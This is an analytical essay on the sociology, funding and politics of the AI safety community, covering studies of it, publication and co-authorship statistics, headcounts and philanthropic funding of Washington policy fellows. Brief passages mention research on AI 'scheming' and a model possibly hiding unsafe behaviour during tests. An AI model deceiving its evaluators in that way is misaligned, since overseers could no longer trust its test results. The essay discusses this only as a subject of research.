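Funders hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test, and to defend their predictions. This brings people into the field who are skilled at prediction but may know little about AI. If a model reaches the score early, some in the field conclude that AI is outpacing efforts to make it safe and that safety research needs more money. An early result is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but it does not by itself show that AI is dangerous. Bill Benzon, a LessWrong regular who commented on Ahmed's essay, called this work "epistemic theater", partly because the surveys of experts he had seen relied on people who chose to take part. That complaint is fair for surveys, but anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, unlike most opinions about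 AI.

The team found research papers on spotting unexpected abilities in larger models, aligning models with human values, and making systems robust against rare disasters such as a crash in automated trading. A catch-all category, "systemic safety", covered privacy, cybersecurity and bias. Grants drew in outsiders. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do safety research. Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors treated this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. Most scientists treat grants that way, and taking one doesn't amount to joining a movement.

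Sponsors of prize competitions offered up to $1 million, split among the winners, for papers or code that addressed a technical problem. They increasingly ran these competitions within academic computer science conferences, where people could enter without having heard of effective altruism. Because the sponsor chooses the problem, a competition can produce sound results on one that few outside researchers would have picked.

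Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these sites sustain an epistemic community, though they define the term more loosely than Peter Haas, whose definition requires recognised competence. They report that policymakers in Europe and America were turning to the community for solutions. But they also describe AI ethics researchers who reject many of its claims, so recognition from other experts was partial at best.

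Some of what Ahmed saw would fit a social movement better than a network of experts. She told Hendrix about people in effective altruism merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Haas expects members of an expert network to share beliefs about cause and effect, so he would find that remark odd. Diani would recognise in it the sense of belonging that holds a movement together.

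### Is it a monoculture?

Ahmed worries most that AI safety could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other ways of thinking about harm from AI. She accepts that more and more newcomers have no tie to effective altruism or longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but argues that they still have to pass through institutions shaped by people with those ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to remedy this insularity with a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders can challenge a claim without trusting whoever made it.

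Some insiders dispute the premise. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* began working on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and despite disliking MIRI's approach. The same thread mentions Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who knows the work of Bostrom and MIRI well but disagrees with them on the details. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* also found plenty of disagreement. However, the interviewer made differences easier to find by asking people to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. Ahmed's team was more likely to find similarities because it studied shared institutions.

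The disagreements are real, but most are between people who share a set of assumptions. Campos and Schiff describe long-running disputes over whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually, and whether companies like Anthropic do more harm than good. People on both sides think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many outsiders doubt that, so they would still see a monoculture.

Ahmed's account has weaknesses. She describes the thinking behind Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit as concerned with a future "hundreds of years from now", but many AI safety researchers expect the danger within decades, even if they also care about people who will live much later. Her team's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that they wanted a "supportive" review process because reviewers elsewhere had objected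 to criticism of the AI community, sometimes on the grounds that it generalised too much about people. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the paper's own review somewhat resembled what it studies, a close-knit group checking its own claims.

The community hardly reacted when someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, and another comment was about formatting. The saved copy of the page has only three comments, too few to show that the community ignores outside criticism.

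### Lawyers without clients

John Bliss studied a much smaller group. He interviewed 53 people and did an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could reduce existential risk. On his CV, Bliss (2024) lists a senior research fellowship at the project in 2022 and 2023 and an affiliation since 2021 with the Institute for Law and AI, the name the project later adopted. Ethnographers often join the groups they study, and people may speak more freely to a fellow member. But someone with a fellowship at an organisation probably hears less from people who thought it was a bad idea.

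Bliss finds that these advocates use a distinctive method he calls the "priorities methodology". They first ask which problem most deserves a lawyer's time, whereas a civil rights lawyer might start with a client or an injustice and look for a suitable case. Effective altruists usually compare problems by how much is at stake, how few people are already working on them and how much extra work would help. The lawyers use formal procedures like this to choose their goals and then their strategies. They also try to limit cognitive biases, such as specialists' tendency to think their own specialty matters most. A lawyer who loves privacy cases might have to give them up because hundreds of others already take them.

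Bliss thinks this approach fits what scholars of law and social change recommend, since it concentrates effort where it should have the most impact. But Bliss finds that it causes trouble when the advocates try to mobilise other lawyers and a broader movement. People who join a campaign usually want some say in its goals, but this approach sets those goals by analysis before they arrive, so a volunteer whose favourite cause scores badly has little reason to stay.

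The method also makes the lawyers hard to hold to account. Lawyers for a cause have long been tempted to put the cause ahead of the client. Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation for the NAACP, argued in 1976 that its lawyers kept pressing for integrated schools when some Black parents cared more about better schools. Those parents could object, but people who haven't been born can't instruct a lawyer, complain about one or hire another, so their advocates have to guess what they would want. Presumably they would want to exist, so preventing extinction is a fairly safe guess. It is much harder to say how much people alive now should give up to prevent it, and Bliss identifies a tension between speaking for future generations and including a diverse range of people from the present one.

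This problem is smaller if the danger is close. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe in the next twenty years are already alive, and campaigners can ask them what they think. Supporters would then be protecting themselves as well as their descendants, so McCarthy and Zald's term "conscience constituent" would fit them less well. AI safety advocates who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a better claim to represent somebody than those who base their case on the distant future.

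Bliss has kept his label in the title of a forthcoming book, *The Maybe?! Movement*, about AI and the politics of deep uncertainty (listed in Bliss 2026).

### The elite-led project

Campos and Schiff review existing literature in their chapter. They conducted no interviews, and they say that interviews and historical research are still needed. Campos is also an insider, as the founder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. The two are nevertheless the most critical of AI safety's lack of public support, which they attribute to how its founders framed the problem.

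MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute believed that AI could endanger everyone, but they presented the solution as technical research. People worried about farm animals can stop eating meat, and people worried about the climate can join a march, but people worried about alignment could do little unless they were good at mathematics or computer science. Campos and Schiff argue that, as a result, the public had no obvious role and few people thought about AI risk until it suddenly became famous. When they wrote, the largest AI safety protest movement was still very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts.

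Campos and Schiff think this deprived AI safety of some useful tactics. Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner, threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations while holding talks with their employees. The threats gave him bargaining power in the talks. AI safety advocates had plenty of friendly contacts inside AI companies but little to threaten the companies with. They also lacked a radical flank, meaning activists whose demands are so extreme that a company may prefer to deal with the moderates. Campos and Schiff admit that radicals can also damage a cause and that researchers still disagree about their overall effect.

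They also criticise AI safety's dependence on a few rich donors. When Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in 2022, his Future Fund collapsed with it. A campaign with thousands of small donors is less vulnerable to any one donor's bankruptcy or disgrace. It also has people who will phone their representatives, which a foundation cannot do for it.

The comparison with climate change is less convincing than the one with animal welfare. Campos and Schiff say that campaigners framed climate change early on as a social problem, but scientists had studied it for decades before the school strikes of 2018 and 2019. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, warned the US Senate about it in 1988. Climate activism and AI safety look more alike when compared at the same age, and an expert-led start doesn't rule out a mass movement later.

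Campos and Schiff are more persuasive about AI safety's unusual choice of allies. People who build AI and people who try to prevent its harms often belong to the same social circles, as if environmentalists and oil executives were close friends. These ties helped the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, persuade the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies to sign its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which made headlines. They may also discourage organisations from funding work that the companies would find too hostile. Campos and Schiff raise this possible conflict of interest but give no example of a grant refused for that reason.

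AI safety advocates largely failed to form an alliance with the AI ethics community, although many of them shared its distrust of AI companies. The two groups first disagreed about which harms mattered more, and then the dispute became personal. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology's dangers, some ethicists asked why he hadn't reacted the same way when Timnit Gebru lost her job there.

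Campos and Schiff use "elite-led", a weaker charge than "elite lobby", to describe the community's origins, donors and lack of ordinary members. They don't show that the community regularly prevailed over organised opponents, which was Robert Dahl's test. Of the other elite projects, they find the open-source internet community and the nuclear safety community most similar, and people don't usually call either one a lobby.

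### Workers, philanthropists and recruits

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, instead studied AI researchers as workers. They shared a culture, as Haas would expect of an epistemic community, which helped them agree on demands. They also had bargaining power because employers were competing for a small number of people with their skills. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. In this explanation, the staff had influence mainly because they would be expensive to replace, and donations and think tanks play a small part.

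Belfield's theory also suggests that AI researchers would lose some of their influence if their shared culture broke down or their skills became common. He lists both Berkeley's Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment, and the AI Now Institute, which focuses on present harms, among the groups that the community had founded. By 2023, safety and ethics researchers were quarrelling in public, and putting them in a single community already looked dated. Belfield also credits AI researchers with contributing to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, but their contributions may not have changed those strategies.

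Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, treat AI safety as one of three projects in effective altruist philanthropy, alongside neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells). In all three, effective altruists justify their giving through claims to scientific and technical expertise. The paper also identifies contested ambitions to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities.

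AI safety may have been the easiest case for donors to shape, because so little existed when they arrived. According to Campos and Schiff, early funders had no university programmes, specialised courses or established reputations to guide them. They often had to pick people before anyone could say what made a safety researcher qualified. Only a minority of staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had technical backgrounds in AI. The early community is hard to call a scientific field in Bourdieu's sense, because donors were helping to decide who would count as a peer.

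Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, makes a more hostile argument in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). Drawing on the movement's own writings, she argues that from the beginning newcomers and the public heard mostly about global poverty, while the core community was already interested in AI, existential risk and the transhumanist hope of improving on the human species. In her view, the movement's apparent turn towards AI in later years made this existing interest visible. If she is right, people who joined the movement to fund malaria nets are poor evidence of public support for AI safety.

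People in the community often reply that they changed their minds openly. The best example is Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and advised against donating to it. Four years later he publicly explained why he had come to take AI risk more seriously, and his foundation became the field's largest funder. Gleiberman could still be right about how the movement presented itself to beginners, but a hidden plan doesn't explain why its most important grant-maker started out as a critic. Her evidence also came from published material, so anyone who read the forums could see what the core was interested in. "Astroturf" is therefore a poor description, though a recruit could reasonably feel misled.

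### Same evidence, different comparisons

Some of the disagreement about labels comes from different readings of the same facts. Ahmed's team and Campos and Schiff all noticed community members taking jobs at AI companies and working on policy. Ahmed's team saw those careers as spreading the ideas of an epistemic community, while Campos and Schiff saw the links with industry as part of an elite coalition with a possible conflict of interest. Benzon, who had been posting on LessWrong for over a year, saw something like the counterculture of the 1960s on a much smaller scale. The choice of comparison drives the label, because comparing the community with animal rights campaigns draws attention to its lack of crowds, while comparing it with physics laboratories highlights its shared methods.

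The remaining differences arise because the studies covered different people. Bliss interviewed legal advocates and their colleagues, who think of their work in terms of causes. The community Belfield studied included Google engineers who may never have worried about extinction. Ahmed's team deliberately left out the AI ethics community, which Belfield had included. Because the groups differ, a finding about one cannot refute a label given to another.

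Nearly all the researchers sampled the core of the community, through forums, funded organisations and willing interviewees. These sources are useful for learning about beliefs, careers and norms, but they are unlikely to include a professor who took one grant and lost interest, a volunteer who quit, or a legislator's aide who heard the arguments and ignored them. Studying those people would help to show where the community ends and how often it fails to persuade or keep people.

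The studies are also getting old. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that campaigners such as ControlAI were now courting the public as well. The protest groups have changed too. Campos and Schiff's remark about tiny protests full of experts may have been accurate when they made it, but it is not a reliable description of the protests in 2026. In November 2023, a commenter on Ahmed's essay had already predicted that newcomers would soon outnumber longstanding members and change the community's character.

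None of these studies can measure the community's influence, although several of their authors make claims about it. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community had been "extraordinarily effective" in media and policy. One of her examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a law designed for national emergencies, to oversee the most powerful models. The order matched the views of people in AI safety, who had long wanted the government to monitor large amounts of computing power. To show that they influenced it, a researcher would need earlier drafts, records of meetings and interviews with the officials who wrote it, as well as evidence of what those officials would have done anyway. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

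## Publications, citations and research standards

AI safety papers increasingly appear where computer scientists normally publish and get past reviewers from outside the community, as they should if AI safety is a scientific field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share devoted to safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook the share for AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300, so more than half of those in the whole period came out in 2025. Most of these conferences cover machine learning in general, and presumably many of their reviewers have no stake in AI safety. Bourdieu thought a scientist's rivals were the best judges of the work, and safety researchers now regularly submit their work to that judgement.

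Silva's main concern is that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The number is low partly because the language model had to put each paper in a single category and was instructed to put discrimination under ethics. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a paper mainly about alignment could still have mentioned race in its abstract.

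### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics researchers can publish at the same conferences without working together. Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations among these researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which covers both subjects. They began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

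Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to camp, so the separation is real. The share was lower when calculated for each camp separately, at 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them but only once in the total.

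These three percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one camp or the other. Yet Roytburg and Miller also report that 51 per cent of the authors they analysed had work that matched both sets of terms. They seem to have either excluded these people or assigned each to one camp. Their claim that four out of five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one subject is therefore too strong. The papers were also less divided than the people. When the study linked papers that shared an author, more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers.

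In a study of co-authorship, researchers describe the connections between AI safety and AI ethics as fragile. To test this, they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps and found that 88.1 per cent ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever they study. Removing the 100 best-connected authors broke the most central connections, but this also happened with shuffled labels. The better evidence of a gap between the camps is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

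Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers that researchers release before peer review. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included them because they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. They added work from 35 labs and individual researchers to an existing collection of safety papers, and took their ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences. They then used a language model to score how far each of the 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4 per cent in a category called "disengagement". Only 59 papers were attempts to bridge the two fields, and 32 were attacks on the other field.

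Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper could receive the label just for never mentioning the other field. Someone writing about a new training method has little reason to discuss biased hiring tools, so this result is better evidence of specialisation than of hostility. The two groups also shared several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

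### Which research counts as safety research

Such a divided literature is hard to reconcile with the simple definition of AI safety as preventing harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but two trends in how researchers use the term conflict with it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that AI safety is mainly about disasters that future systems might cause, which leaves bias and privacy at the margins. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards in a system, estimate how likely they are and try to reduce them. This definition would exclude Bostrom's theoretical work on why an intelligent machine might seek resources, and proposals to license the training of very large models,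 because neither uses engineering methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that researchers ought to use the Safety Conception, because it best explains why the field's typical projects belong together and best helps to reduce harm. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work much the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

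Under the Catastrophic Conception, a study of a current model counts as safety research only if the researcher also assumes that the findings will carry over to future models. If two teams ran similar experiments and only one spelled out this assumption, only that team would be doing safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping.

An obvious objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, but would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, which they suspect it would not. They conclude that research on both kinds of harm should appear in the same venues, that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should be open to projects that never mention catastrophe.

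Their point about shared methods is more convincing than their point about reducing harm. Ranking every project by the harm it would prevent would serve a community well if its members could agree on the ranking. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will not agree, and separate specialties let both groups get on with their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also aim to improve the concept of AI safety, so their conclusion is about what the field should become. The co-authorship figures suggest that safety and ethics are still fairly separate communities.

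### Standards of proof

A field also needs ways to tell strong evidence from weak. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers. Most AI researchers show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something dangerous, even when somebody is trying to make it. A success rate of 99.9 per cent gives little assurance if one of the remaining cases could be a catastrophe. An advanced model might also hide its unsafe behaviour during a test.

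Navaie's code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models before publication, unless doing so posed a documented danger. They would report failed experiments, disclose their funding and keep an up-to-date record of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, at least one independent team would have to try to break the result.

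Navaie tried out five simple markers of good practice on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. He did all the coding himself, and the sample was so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 27.8 per cent. He is now working on a larger study with a second coder.

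The absence of replications is weaker evidence of poor standards than it seems, because a paper that announces a new result can rarely cite someone else's replication of it. Looking for replications published later would be a fairer test. Navaie also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, although he says that independent replication is uncommon there too.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of evidence to collect. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. It found broad agreement that research on human participants was valuable, but little agreement on which methods produced valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value human-participant research less and collaborated across disciplines less often.

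Haas required members of an epistemic community to share tests of validity, so this disagreement counts against treating safety and ethics researchers as one. It is weaker evidence about safety researchers alone, because the survey combined the two groups. Bo and her colleagues also recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, whose attendees are probably more willing than most researchers to work with the other group.

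### The charge of insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers built their own system for training newcomers, finding money and publishing results. The outlet discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of that system. Some researchers publish first, or mainly, on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities said they avoided the usual conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

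Forum posts were once a large part of the literature. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an analysis in which the combined number of Alignment Forum posts and preprints rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints.

Critics say this isolation has damaged the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They warned that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. These critics take the danger seriously, so they are harder to dismiss as hostile outsiders.

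Defenders can reply that much of this is normal in machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review has its own problems, and ICML, a leading conference, condemned reviewers who used ChatGPT to do their reviews for them. Companies now build the most advanced models and keep them closed, so many researchers of all kinds feel they have to work in industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of AI research in general, also reports that papers with Big Tech funding are more insular.

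This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preprints and company laboratories disqualify AI safety as a science, since they would also disqualify most of machine learning. It is a weaker defence of the field's standards, because if Navaie is right that a claim of safety needs unusually strong evidence, matching the rest of machine learning is not enough.

Company control over publication is a more serious problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about the company's image rather than the quality of the work. Companies can hold back any kind of AI research, but a suppressed safety paper might contain evidence that the company's own product is dangerous. Outsiders who read only the published papers would then overestimate the product's safety.

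The charge that AI safety research is insular is also becoming outdated. Most of the conference papers that Silva counted came out after Krueger collected those excuses. Applications to MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Many of the new researchers probably learned their standards in ordinary computer science departments.

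### How many people work in AI safety

A headcount posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 counted about 1,100 full-time jobs in the field, roughly 600 technical and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimate was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* repeats the total of 1,100 and gives annual growth of 21 to 30 per cent since 2020, but going from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires about 40 per cent a year.

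The numbers don't match because they measure different things. The 21 per cent applies only to technical staff and comes from a curve fitted to 2010–2025. Between the two headcounts, technical posts doubled, or grew about 26 per cent a year, while non-technical posts increased fivefold, or about 71 per cent a year. EA Crux Project gives a 30 per cent growth rate for non-technical staff, but the headcount's author described that growth with a straight line, which has no constant percentage rate.

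The two totals also come from different lists of organisations. The 2025 list gives each organisation's founding year and a single estimate of its staff. The organisations founded by 2022 account for roughly 700 posts, compared with the 400 counted at the time. Some will have hired since, so 700 is probably too high for 2022, but the earlier count probably missed some organisations. If the 2022 total were 700, growth would be only about 17 per cent a year. The evidence supports only a range for the true rate, probably 17 to 40 per cent.

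Even the 2025 total is rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that it had about 18 full-time technical staff, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The list counts 25 posts at a Cambridge centre, where one researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The count also misses academics who work on safety but belong to organisations that don't use the label. Earlier estimates were no more precise. One of the methods in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk* gave a 90 per cent range of 125 to 1,848 for technical staff alone.

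Not all of the 1,100 posts are held by scientists. About 600 are technical, which would be a respectable size for a research specialty. The rest cover protest organisers, lobbyists and civil servants as well as policy researchers. They include 20 posts at PauseAI, 10 at ControlAI and 50 at the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They also include posts at the AI Now Institute, which would normally count as AI ethics.

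### Who chose the questions

Publications are good evidence that AI safety contains a distinct research community, but they can't show whether its funders set the questions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be right, but a researcher could write the same paper out of interest in the subject or to get funding. Acknowledgements show who paid for the work, but not what the researchers would otherwise have studied. An investigator would learn more by comparing research plans from before and after a funder announced its priorities, or by checking what people worked on once their grants ended.

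Publications also can't show that the community's policy work is science. An experiment can establish whether a particular training method makes a model less likely to help someone build a weapon. But a government's decision to license the training of such models should also depend on how much risk people will accept, who would bear the costs and how far they trust the regulator. Social scientists can study parts of that question, and reviewers can check their work, but much of the community's policy advice reaches officials as briefings and draft bills, which conference reviewers never see. An alignment researcher's publication record is a much stronger reason to trust their claims about how models behave than their views on which law to pass.

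## Grants, fellowships and think tanks

One couple funds much of the AI safety policy work in Washington, including the salaries of people who advise members of Congress. Washington is therefore the best place to look for an elite lobby. Such a lobby would need a few large funders, private access to officials and a record of beating organised opponents. The funders and the access are easy to document, but victories over organised opponents are much harder to find.

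### From donor to desk

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share went to global health. Tuna compares AI with nuclear energy. She thinks early accidents and the resulting regulation held nuclear energy back for decades, and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left the industry more room to grow. The couple therefore funds policy advocacy and lobbying as well as research.

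Most of this money passes through Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its home page, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, reports over $4 billion in grants since 2014 across all causes. The total for AI is less clear, but Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put it at more than $330 million by October 2023. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* later counted Coefficient's public grants but had no figure for its private ones. The $330 million is therefore a minimum, and it is out of date. Coefficient is still expanding, and in September 2026 it was using Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) to look for founders for new AI safety organisations.

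One recipient is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in policy jobs. Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

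Horizon gives its fellows ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host and pays them for one or two years. It advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Some fellows have more than one host. Brian O'Neil, for example, had just finished a master's degree on biological threats and was due to start at a security think tank and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its job advert, *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*.

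The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 probably lets non-profits pay fellows in the executive branch but not in Congress, although Politico and the Examiner both write that it covers both. Under the act, a federal agency can borrow staff from a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit, and the two sides agree on who pays the salary. The act's definition of a federal agency includes executive departments and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it does not name the offices of senators and representatives, or their committees.

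Congressional offices take fellows under their chamber's ethics rules. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. Senate supervisors must report anyone who works for them for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source, and must name that source. Think tanks are private employers, so they need only a grant or a contract to take on a fellow.

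Fellows do ordinary staff work. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". The Examiner found two profiles on Horizon's site that mention controls on exporting advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists and many national security hawks support. One fellow worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a data scientist, studied the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government.

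### What Politico found and what it inferred

Politico found that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

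Politico also traced the funder's ties to the companies that such a law would regulate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once lived with her brother Dario, the chief executive.

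Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. In early 2025, he and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million that November. The transfer largely removes the suspicion that they were trying to get richer. It does less to answer worries about friendship and shared beliefs, since a grant-maker can be lenient with a company without owning any of it.

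Politico inferred from these ties that the network was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from problems such as bias and misinformation, and that this might benefit the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench those companies. Her worry was reasonable, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June.

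Politico did not show that a fellow changed a vote or a bill. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was working on licensing. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip manufacturing and research. These offices had an interest in playing down outside help, so their answers don't prove the fellows lacked influence, but Politico published nothing that contradicted them.

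The article's best evidence of lobbying concerned a think tank, the RAND Corporation. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a rival philanthropy. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft wasn't final. Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, and Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In 2024, Romney and three colleagues proposed a framework for guarding against extreme AI risks.

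Neither Romney's framework nor Blumenthal's licensing plan became law. Companies including IBM and Meta campaigned against strict rules, and by the spring of 2024 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, was calling licensing "the wrong path". By Robert Dahl's standard, a group has to win contested decisions to count as an elite. The network lost on licensing, the proposal that most alarmed the critics in Politico's coverage.

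### Think tanks and newsrooms

The think-tank grants Politico listed were much larger than the money for fellows. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Open Philanthropy ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Together, these grants were more than 30 times the size of Horizon's first. RAND received $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity a month later. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and had overseen technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023, he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. His career resembles the movement between powerful institutions that C. Wright Mills described in The Power Elite.

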